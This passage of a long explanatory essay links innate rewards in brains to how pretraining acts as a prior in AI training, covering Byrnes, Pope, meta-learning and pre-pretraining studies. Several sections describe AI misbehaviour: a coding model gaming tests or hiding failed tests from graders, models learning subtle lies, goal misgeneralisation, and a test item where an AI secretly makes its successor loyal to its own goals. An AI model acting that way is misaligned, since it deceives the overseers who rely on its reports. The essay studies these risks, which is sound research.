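Byrnes admits he doesn't know the imprinting literature well. His assumption that the training stops permanently looks doubtful, at least for chicks, because chicks that had imprinted on a red box later shifted towards a stuffed hen. But the basic idea doesn't depend on that assumption.

### From a flinch to a word

Byrnes applies the same idea to fear in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Marblestone presented it as an answer to Sutskever in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

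The process starts with the parts of the brain that work from birth, which have their own rough form of vision. When something small and dark darts towards a person, these parts make the person flinch. They respond to simple patterns of shape and movement, so a harmless centipede can trigger a flinch, while a venomous spider that sits still may not.

A second circuit, which Byrnes would look for mainly in the amygdala and nearby areas, learns to predict the flinch. It receives signals from the cortex, where the person's concepts are, and strengthens its connections to whichever concepts are active just before a flinch. Byrnes doesn't commit himself to a formula, but a simple textbook rule would be

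$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of concept $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the concept is active and 0 if it isn't. The prediction $\hat{y}$ is the sum of the weights of the active concepts. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the person flinches and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The circuit's prediction can then trigger the reaction by itself. A person who has never flinched at the words "there's a spider on your back" still tenses up on hearing them, even without seeing a spider. The words activate the same concept of a spider that was active during earlier flinches.

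In the LessWrong discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes relays the objection that if a spider lands on an exercise bike, the person should also learn to fear exercise bikes. He agrees that they would, but only very slightly. Under the rule above, with a learning rate of 0.1, the first flinch gives the spider and the bike a weight of 0.1 each. Nine more spiders in other places raise the spider's weight to 0.65, while ten uneventful encounters with exercise bikes lower the bike's weight to about 0.03.

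By the same rule, the connection should weaken each time people talk about spiders when none is present, which they often do. Byrnes therefore proposes that this circuit learns little or nothing unless the person is paying attention to what is in front of them. He also thinks the crude detector forces attention onto the spider, so that someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift doesn't learn to fear her instead. Forced attention might also help explain Cook and Mineka's results. If a snake-like shape grabbed the monkeys' attention and flowers didn't, the monkeys would have connected another monkey's terror with the toy snake more easily.

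### Wanting to be admired

Byrnes thinks that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He points out that young children want admiration even when it brings them nothing else. He also says he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. These examples don't settle the question, because people could learn to enjoy admiration in general after it has often led to something good, much as they learn to enjoy being paid.

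Byrnes's explanation of the drive begins with inborn detectors for other people, which fits the evidence that newborns turn towards faces. A predictor then learns to respond to just the thought of a person. He next assumes that the concept of pleasure is active when people feel pleasure and when they see someone else enjoying something. When another person comes to mind, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body's feelings. A signal of pleasure at that moment therefore reflects the other person's pleasure, and an inborn circuit can respond to it.

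Suppose the circuit rewards us when someone we like is pleased. It would respond most strongly when, for example, a friend turns and makes eye contact, and at those moments the friend is often thinking about us. The circuit would then reward us for pleasing the friend, which is close to rewarding us for being admired. Genes wouldn't have to describe social standing, because each person would learn what earns admiration where they live.

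Byrnes is confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, but calls his examples of social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best." The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the theory as a sketch. One reader objected that if thinking "she's happy" produced a reward, people could cheer themselves up by imagining happy friends. Byrnes replied that we can't decide to believe that a sad friend is happy. But he declined to explain part of his reasoning because he doesn't want to discuss the relevant details of brain algorithms publicly, so this part of the theory is hard to assess.

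### Evidence from animal brains

Marblestone describes some of the supporting evidence in Asterisk. Researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after a reunion. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes expects most of the inborn rules to be. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This suggests a brain can train many separate predictors at once.

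Songbirds provide the most relevant evidence, because their rewards depend on something they have learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the remembered song. The bird seems to learn which song to match but to inherit the desire to match it.

The evidence is fairly good for inborn social rewards and for learning that attaches rewards to new things, but Byrnes's account of how people come to want admiration is still a conjecture. The evidence above doesn't show that people have a predictor that connects status with an inborn reward, or that the shifts of attention his account requires occur. Marblestone supports the theory but describes it as "far from validated in its details," and he told Patel that the next experiment isn't obvious.

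### Rewards that stand in for fitness

Marblestone explains that a single inherited reward for reproducing successfully wouldn't work, because an animal that learned only from death or a failure to mate would learn too late. Animals can learn much earlier from food, warmth and play.

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a population in which each creature inherited two networks. One rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, and the creature adjusted it during its life to get higher ratings. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) notes that the inherited rewards could mutate, so selection could improve them. Selection favoured creatures whose built-in ratings led them to learn useful behaviour, even though those ratings didn't refer to reproduction.

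Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition of the best reward for a particular learner:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\big[F(h)\big]$$

An environment $E$ is drawn at random from a range of environments $P$. The learner spends its life there trying to maximise the reward $r$, which produces a life history $h$ with fitness $F(h)$. The outer loop keeps the reward function that leads to the highest average fitness, but the learner experiences only $r$, not $F$.

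The reward function that leads to the highest fitness can differ from fitness itself. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, mentions a simulation called the hungry-thirsty task. Food and water were in different places, and the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Its fitness depended only on avoiding hunger, but the best reward function also rewarded it for not being thirsty.

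A made-up example shows why. Suppose an agent wandering at random takes 20 steps to find water and then has ten steps before it gets thirsty again. If it finds food within those ten steps one time in five, its first meal will take about 150 steps on average. An agent rewarded only for eating has nothing to learn from until then, while one also rewarded for drinking can start learning after about 20 steps. With unlimited time, the extra reward might make no difference. *medR* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a program that recommends hospital treatments, using a stable body as a stand-in for the patient's survival.

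Singh and colleagues also use their framework to explain curiosity. They describe experiments in which monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward, and hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar places before eating. Children explore so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned to do it by connecting exploration with food. Curiosity probably helped their ancestors survive, but children don't explore in order to have more descendants.

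### What human goals might imply for AI

Some AI safety researchers see evolution as a warning about AI training. Natural selection favoured reproductive fitness for billions of years, yet it produced people who want food, sex and admiration and who use contraception. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate how training could produce a system that pursues a different objective from the one it was trained on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar comparison central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

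*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes's 2025 review of the debate, quotes earlier versions of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that worked during training and goes wrong later. Soares adds that our ancestors couldn't think about genetic fitness, and that when people became able to understand it, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food.

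Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell, among others, think this exaggerates the failure. Most people still want children, and humans are far from extinct. Byrnes replies that if people wanted to maximise their fitness, they would pay their life savings to be sperm donors.

### Pope's reply

Pope accepts that people don't aim at fitness, but he thinks we can't learn much about AI from this. Evolution changed genes slightly once per generation, while each brain was learning all the time. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in one generation, assuming two updates a second for 20 years. Evolution couldn't correct any of these updates, because it could affect later lives only through inherited genes. But developers train the network whose behaviour they care about, and they can inspect it during training.

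Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans on the savannah and then released them into a world of ice cream. Someone alive today learned in the modern world from the start. In his terms, ancient and modern people are separate training runs on different data, so a difference between them doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change. To repeat evolution's failure for the same reasons, he thinks, developers would have to do all of the following:

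- build an inner learner whose own objective makes no reference to human values
- give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer loop
- let it run without supervision

Mowshowitz didn't find this reassuring. In a published response, he argued that if a person's goals depend so heavily on the details of what they learn from, an AI's goals may too, and developers keep changing those details. He also argued that if people had turned out to be devoted to their genetic fitness, we would count it as good news for AI, so the fact that they didn't must count as bad news.

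Bayes' rule shows where they disagree. Let $G$ be the claim that training generally fails to instil its own objective, and $H$ the observation that humans don't aim at fitness. Observing $H$ multiplies the odds of $G$ by

$$\frac{P(H \mid G)}{P(H \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Pope thinks both probabilities are close to 1 because evolution worked so indirectly that humans would have ended up with other goals whether or not $G$ is true. Observing $H$ therefore barely changes the odds of $G$. If $P(H \mid \text{not } G)$ were only 0.5, those odds would double. I think Pope has the better case, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to adopt as a goal. Mowshowitz's first point still stands, though, since it concerns how sensitive training is to its details and doesn't need evolution as evidence.

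### A designer who came back later

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He imagines a designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tested them in the Africa of that time, where they did well, and then left them alone. When she returned in 2025, she found people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary worlds in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

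Ev chose every reward herself, but the results still surprised her because her creations had changed their surroundings until the rewards no longer led to the behaviour she wanted. Byrnes expects something similar if an AI can keep inventing new technology and ideas. Pope had already objected to putting programmers in evolution's place, since the reasons behind their choices are so different. But Ev's problem arises for anyone who writes a reward function and lets a learner run for a long time, so this version of the argument doesn't depend on how evolution works.

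It does depend on the absence of supervision. Byrnes accepts that developers can watch a system far more closely than Ev did, but he doubts they will stay closely involved in everything an advanced AI works out. He also presents the optimists' view that preferences can extend further than abilities. For example, he doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he already opposes making one.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

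Most of the comparison between pretraining and evolution fails. Pretraining uses the loss to adjust the same weights that produce each prediction, so no inherited reward circuit sits between the objective and the behaviour. The balance between learning in pretraining and adapting to a prompt is also the reverse of the balance between evolution and lifetime learning. The smaller Olmo 3 model was pretrained on about six million times as many tokens as a million-token prompt contains.

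The premise that a system need not want what its training scored does carry over to pretraining. A base model that continues a jealous letter is imitating a person with jealous motives, not trying to lower its loss. This isn't a failure in itself, because developers don't want an assistant that cares about predicting text. The risk is that the model learns to imitate people with bad goals, and we can't estimate from human evolution how often an assistant will resemble them.

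Reinforcement learning is closer to Ev's situation. If a coding model gets a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests, the reward is the same whether the model is trying to write good software, pass the tests or please whoever checks them. These goals may lead to different behavior when the tests are poor, just as a taste for sugar stopped leading people to a good diet when sweets became cheap. Researchers can measure which goal a model has learned, so they don't need to infer it from evolution. Unlike Ev, they can also change the reward as soon as they see a problem.

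Turner's obstacle is also smaller in post-training, because the model already has a concept of honesty when it starts, and so do the people who grade its answers. An infant's inborn circuits have to work with much cruder signals. But graders' mistakes can still affect what the model learns. If an inborn spider detector mistakes centipedes for spiders, the predictor it trains will learn to fear centipedes. Similarly, a model trained by graders who miss subtle lies may learn that subtle lies are acceptable.

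Pope's point about separate training runs doesn't settle how a trained model will behave in new conditions. Kendrick's fostered male goats are a closer comparison for that than modern humans, because each goat learned in one setting and then moved to another. They still preferred sheep after years among other goats.

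## How a model's starting point acts as a prior

Like Kendrick's fostered goats, a language model can keep what it learned early, because each stage of training starts from the previous stage's weights. If later training is short, or has little to do with a particular behaviour, much of that behaviour remains. This is true whether pretraining is more like evolution or lifetime learning, and in simple cases we can calculate how much remains.

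### One weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$. Pretraining has left it at $\theta_0$, and $\theta^*$ is the best value for the post-training data. The simplest loss with its minimum at $\theta^*$ is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{h}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^2$$

where the curvature $h$ is how sharply the loss rises on either side of the minimum. The gradient is $h(\theta - \theta^*)$, so each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining gap by $1 - \eta h$. After $k$ steps,

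$$\theta_k - \theta^* = (1 - \eta h)^k (\theta_0 - \theta^*)$$

If $\eta h = 0.1$, 35% of the gap remains after 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50.

A Bayesian learner, which combines a prior with the data according to the rules of probability, can end up at exactly the same weight. Suppose its prior is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on $\theta_0$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the data. Its most probable weight is the one that minimises

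$$\frac{h}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^2 + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}(\theta - \theta_0)^2$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the starting point. At the minimum, the share of the gap that remains is $1/(1 + h\sigma^2)$. Stopping after 10 steps therefore gives the same answer as a prior with a variance of about $1.9/h$. Stopping after 50 steps corresponds to a variance about a hundred times larger, and so to a much weaker prior.

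A real model has billions of weights, and the curvature differs from one direction to another. In a direction that the new data hardly constrain, $\eta h$ might be 0.01, which leaves 61% of the gap after 50 steps. If the curvature is zero, training never narrows the gap. So if post-training includes plenty of arithmetic and almost nothing about keeping promises, we should expect the model's arithmetic to change much more than its treatment of promises.

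A model's starting point loses influence as training takes more steps, even if those steps repeat the same ten examples. This makes it an imperfect match for a Bayesian prior, which loses influence as more data come in.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The curvature of a deep network's loss changes as the weights move, and very different weights can fit the same data equally well. The starting point may then determine which of these solutions training reaches, and more training won't necessarily change that. In this respect, the one-weight calculation understates how much the starting point matters.

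The calculation also treats distance between weights as a measure of difference in behaviour. In a large network it often isn't, as the experiments with evolution strategies suggested. A small change to the right weights could completely alter a model's manner.

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) links starting points to priors in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the search for starting weights that train well on many tasks. It shows that this search can be understood as a form of Bayesian inference that estimates a shared prior from those tasks. But Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, point out that the result guarantees only that the network gets some prior, which depends on the architecture and may not match the tasks. We should expect a prior from pretraining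 to match even less well, since the pretraining loss doesn't select weights for how well they will learn later.

### A penalty for leaving the base model

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those of the model it started from. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then tries to maximise

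$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the same probability after training, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the ideal result of such training is

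$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Call this distribution $\pi^*$, and let $Z$ be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \log Z - \frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, raising $J$ brings the model closer to $\pi^*$, and $J$ is highest when the model equals $\pi^*$. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A large $\beta$ makes the reward weak evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that the penalty follows naturally from treating fine-tuning as Bayesian inference.

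Suppose a coding model can either admit that its program failed a test or hide the failure. If admitting it earns $2\beta$ more reward, training multiplies the odds of hiding it by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. The table shows the effect on two models that start out hiding failures at different rates.

| Reward | Model that starts at 40% | Model that starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting the failure earns $2\beta$ more | 8% | 1.5% |
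| Both earn the same | 40% | 10% |
| Hiding the failure earns $\beta$ more | 64% | 23% |

The middle row represents graders who can't tell that the model has hidden anything. Training may improve the program in other ways, but the model keeps hiding failures just as often. In the last row, the graders prefer the answer that sounds successful, and both models get worse.

In every row, the first model's odds of hiding a failure are six times the second's, as they were at the start. To reduce the first model's probability of hiding a failure to 1.5%, the developer would need a reward difference of about $3.8\beta$ instead of $2\beta$. Training can therefore overcome a bad starting point, but only if the reward difference between the two behaviours is large enough.

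The formula describes the result of ideal training, which real training may not reach. A good behaviour that is extremely rare in the starting model may hardly ever be rewarded, and so may stay rare, as with Karpathy's early web agents. The formula also applies only to the prompts that training covers. If developers reward honesty about failed tests, the effect on honesty about medical advice depends on how the model generalises. If developers remove the penalty, the formula puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward, so the prior matters only when several answers tie.

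*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in practice, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. That fits the one-weight example, where stopping early and adding a penalty gave the same answer.

### Choosing a prior and putting it into a network

Developers usually get whatever prior pretraining happens to produce. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to choose one in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They wrote a program that generates formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One such set is AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The program builds the rules from a few basic operations, such as repetition, and produces simple rules more often than complicated ones.

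They then applied Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning to 25,000 of these languages. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some strings and used its errors on other strings to adjust the starting weights. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. Transformers benefited less from the same procedure.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 formal languages from earlier research. They compared it with a Bayesian program that searches for the rule behind a set of strings. An ordinary network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program to reach the same scores. The network with the chosen starting weights needed about as many as the Bayesian program. It also took at most five minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian program took up to seven days.

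To check which prior they had put in, they left one operation out of the practice languages at a time. When they left out repetition, the network did much worse on eight test languages that require it, but when they left out "synchrony", which makes one part of a string match another, it still did well on those eight. Leaving out either operation hurt its performance on eight other languages that require both.

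The effects were much smaller in English. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children, then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The network with the chosen starting weights scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75. In a 2023 preprint, McCoy and Griffiths reported a bigger difference when data were scarce. With a small network and one thirty-second of the text, the chosen starting weights gave a score of 51.2, compared with 57.4 for ordinary ones. A prior should matter most when data are scarce, just as a built-in preference helps an animal most when it has little time to learn. A published comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations don't show rapid learning of English.

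### Whether it was really a prior

Goodale and colleagues doubt that the network had learned to expect simple rules. They made complicated rules more common in the practice languages, and the network could still do just as well afterwards. Practice on a single language sometimes helped as much as practice on 5,000, as long as that language required something useful, such as counting. If the network had absorbed a prior over languages, practising on only one should have made it expect that language every time. The benefit disappeared with a similar architecture that can't count.

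They conclude that the practice builds mechanisms, such as a counter, that later training can easily reuse. For early training, a small collection of data that forces the network to develop the right mechanism may therefore be more useful than a large one with the right mixture of examples.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a starting point isn't a prior in the usual sense, because nothing in the later training objective refers back to it. McCoy and Griffiths had trained their network on each test language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. Well and colleagues extended this to 55 passes. With more training, the network fitted its training strings better but predicted new strings worse, most clearly when few of the test strings had appeared in training.

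They also tested whether the network had learned an exact rule. In one language, every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network could predict where a string would end if the string had up to 38 As, but for longer strings it predicted the end too early. The Bayesian program had found the rule itself, which works for any length.

The one-weight calculation already suggests that a starting point's influence will fade with repeated passes, so the result with longer training isn't very surprising, but it does show that the number of passes is part of the prior. A developer who relies on a good base model could weaken its influence just by training longer on the same post-training examples.

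### Brackets before English

Meta-learning takes a lot of compute because every adjustment requires training a copy of the network. A simpler method, called pre-pretraining, is to train a model on artificial data in the ordinary way before training it on text. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) used this method to give GPT-2-sized transformers a particular structural bias before training them on limited amounts of English, Japanese or Basque. McCoy and Griffiths found that ordinary training on their artificial languages worked much worse than meta-learning, but other artificial languages have given better results.

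In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) got their best results from strings of brackets such as ([{])}, where every bracket that opens must eventually close but pairs may cross. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about 30 million tokens of brackets and then on text. It needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer than the 1.63 billion that a model trained only on text needed to reach the same loss. Each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of text.

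Hu and colleagues ran several controls with a smaller model:

- Random strings made the model worse than having no first stage.
- Strings that copied the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples, without following the rule, helped less than the real strings.
- A first stage of ordinary text didn't improve the model's judgements of grammar, though every formal language they tried did.
- Too much training on brackets made the model worse at text.

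A transformer has many attention heads, which relate each token to earlier ones. Hu and colleagues also identified the half of the heads that mattered most for matching brackets, then trained the model on text and switched off the other half. The model did better than it did with a random half switched off, so the heads that had learned to match brackets were apparently still useful for English.

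### Patterns on a grid

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used data even less like language. They started with a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell held one of ten symbols. A small network with random weights then repeatedly updated every cell according to its neighbours. Each sequence came from a different random network, so the model had to work out a new rule from the sequence before it could predict what came next.

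Models first trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns learned web text, mathematics and code up to 1.6 times faster, and their final perplexity was typically 4–6% lower. Lee and colleagues then first trained another model on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, about ten times as much data. The model that started with patterns still ended with 5% lower perplexity on ordinary web text. They suggest that early training on text mostly teaches shallow, local associations, such as which words tend to go together, while a model can't predict the patterns without finding a rule.

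The gains on reasoning tests were modest. On a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the share the model solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

To find out where the benefit was stored, they reset different parts of the model to random weights before it began training on text. Resetting the attention layers did the most damage. Keeping the learned weights in the layers that process each token separately hurt later learning of web text but made almost no difference for code. The best patterns depended on what the model trained on next. Web text benefited most from complicated patterns that a compression program could not shrink below half their size. Code, which is more regular, benefited most from patterns that shrank to 30–40% of their size.

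### A better random start

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* casts doubt on how much of this would help a developer. It first reproduced the effect of the grid patterns in a 400-million-parameter model, finding a 5.4% improvement. It then changed only the scale of the random numbers that initialize the model's token representations. With that change, the model without patterns improved by 9%, and the patterns no longer made any difference. The patterns had still helped when Lee and colleagues compared their method with one other way of setting the starting weights, so the result depends on which alternative researchers try.

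Both brackets and patterns still improved on the best ordinary starting weights when text was very scarce, at 50 or 100 million tokens, which is closer to what a child hears. With a billion tokens, the advantage was gone. When the first stage had to share a fixed computing budget with text, spending the whole budget on text was at least as good for predicting text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

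The model also forgot its first stage, with its loss on the artificial data starting to rise as soon as training on text began. This also happened when the first stage was computer code, although ordinary text contains many of the same tokens. Making the early data 5% of every batch prevented the forgetting but didn't clearly improve the model's English.

This could still be consistent with the finding that English reuses the bracket-matching heads. A model can lose its skill with brackets but keep part of the mechanism for another purpose, much as people can forget their school Latin but still find Italian easier because of it. We can't distinguish this from complete forgetting by measuring loss on the early data. Either way, a developer who wants a behaviour to last probably shouldn't rely on early training data that never appears again.

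### Biases from architecture, objective and early data

With random weights, a network already favours simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* finds that the probability of such a network computing a function $f$ roughly follows

$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

where $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the function's shortest description. A function that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less likely. But there are also about a thousand times as many functions of that length, so the bias is only just strong enough to stop complicated functions from crowding out simple ones.

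A bias from the architecture lasts through training, because training doesn't change the architecture. Such biases are also very general. An engineer can choose an architecture that can count, or one that favours simple functions, but nobody knows how to design one that favours honesty.

A bias in the training objective lasts as long as the developer keeps that objective. For example, a penalty for diverging from the base model applies at every training step, so its effect doesn't fade with repeated passes over the data, as the effect of a starting point does. But the penalty preserves the base model's bad behaviour along with the good.

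Early data can produce much more specific biases, since a developer can write examples of almost anything. But later training can overwrite these biases, and their effect depends on the other choices. For example, practice at counting didn't help a network that was incapable of counting, and a different scale of starting weights removed the benefit of the grid patterns.

The learning algorithm may limit what any of these biases can achieve. Byrnes points out that nobody can give a general-purpose algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Knoche replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could probably learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, and put the chance at 60%. Even on his estimate, a good starting point doesn't yet explain all of the human advantage.

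### From skills to values

These experiments with artificial data all measured how well models predicted text, judged grammar or answered test questions. None measured whether a model was honest or kind, and values might last for more or less time than these skills.

Matching brackets helps a model predict English, so training on English tends to preserve the mechanism. A tendency to be honest may barely affect the loss when the later data are, say, mathematics problems. In the one-weight calculation, this would correspond to a curvature close to zero, so the tendency could outlast a skill that conflicts with the new data. However, the weights behind it probably have other uses, so training on mathematics might change the model's honesty as a side effect. Researchers could test this by taking two base models that differ mainly in how honest they are, training both on the same mathematics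 problems, and checking whether the difference shrinks.

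## Which dispositions pretraining sets and how long they last

Several research groups have run experiments close to this one. Some swap the fine-tuning data of finished base models, much as Kendrick and colleagues swapped the mothers of lambs and goat kids in their cross-fostering experiment. Others train base models on slightly different text, give them all the same post-training and check which differences remain.

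### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Many people would rather have an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% death rate, although the two are the same. Psychologists call such systematic errors of judgement cognitive biases, and language models have many of them too. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated whether a model's biases come from pretraining, its fine-tuning data or chance.

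The experiment used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction collection normally used to fine-tune each. Each model was fine-tuned on both collections with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. If biases come from the fine-tuning data, models trained on the same collection should end up with similar biases, whereas each model should keep its own pattern across both collections if biases come from pretraining.

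To measure a bias, they asked the same question with and without something that shouldn't matter. In a test of anchoring, for example, one version asks how much the model would allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, is the bias score. The scores for all 32 biases make up the model's bias vector:

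$$\mathbf{v} = (v_1, v_2, \dots, v_{32})$$

Models with similar biases have vectors that lie close together. To see which grouping fits best, take each model's average distance $a$ to the others in its own group and its average distance $b$ to those in the other group. The silhouette score is the average over all models of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the grouping explains almost nothing.

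| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random choice | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer together than models with different pretraining, while sharing fine-tuning data made models only about 4% closer. Pretraining mattered more, but two models with the same pretraining still differed nearly as much as two with different pretraining.

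Chance accounts for some of this. A bias could be close to zero with one random seed and strong with another. Even averages over three seeds correlated only moderately with the biases of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A researcher who tests a single fine-tuned model can therefore easily mistake a chance result for an effect of training.

The base models showed very little bias. On a test of whether a model judges a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning. After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. Pretraining had apparently made each model prone to develop the bias in one direction, much as Cook and Mineka's monkeys were prone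 to develop a fear of snakes before they had one.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their pretraining text, so the experiment can't show which of these matters. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are more alike, using versions fine-tuned by other people. But nobody had designed any of the fine-tuning data to change these biases. In the one-weight calculation, a direction that the new data hardly constrain stays near its starting point, so we should expect pretraining to dominate here. A developer who wants an honest model will deliberately train for honesty, and the result may be quite different.

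### Adding examples of AI behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to change a disposition. Pretraining text contains a lot about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or fight people. They suspected that a model trained on this text will behave like the AIs described there when it has to write as an AI assistant.

The study compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model trained on ordinary text. Another trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's synthetic documents and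 badly in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from books, articles and interviews about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 main questions, Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which they held out to see whether the effect would carry over to them.

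The researchers tested the four base models, then gave them all the same post-training, which consisted of about two million example conversations followed by preference tuning. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The post-trained models had a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, main questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
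|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the ordinary base model had close to no preference, and the misaligned examples only moved it to chance. They made no difference on the held-out questions. The aligned examples produced a strong preference for the aligned option that carried over to those questions, and they worked much better than filtering. This helps developers, because writing good examples is easier than finding and removing every bad one.

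Most of the difference between the ordinary model and the one trained with aligned examples survived post-training. But the safety examples in post-training mainly taught the models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests, not to avoid deceiving their developers or seeking power. When the system prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 41% of the time, only slightly less often than before post-training. Post-training aimed at these choices might have made the models behave much more alike.

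The model trained on misaligned examples is harder to explain. It began as the worst of the four and ended up better than the ordinary model, including on the held-out questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on text about bad behaviour helps a model recognise it, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. However, this model began to improve early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on misaligned examples at the same rate. They found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would account for this. They could afford only one training run for each kind of text, at about $35,000 a run, so the result might not recur with another seed and would be a poor reason to train a model on bad examples.

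### Adding the same examples late

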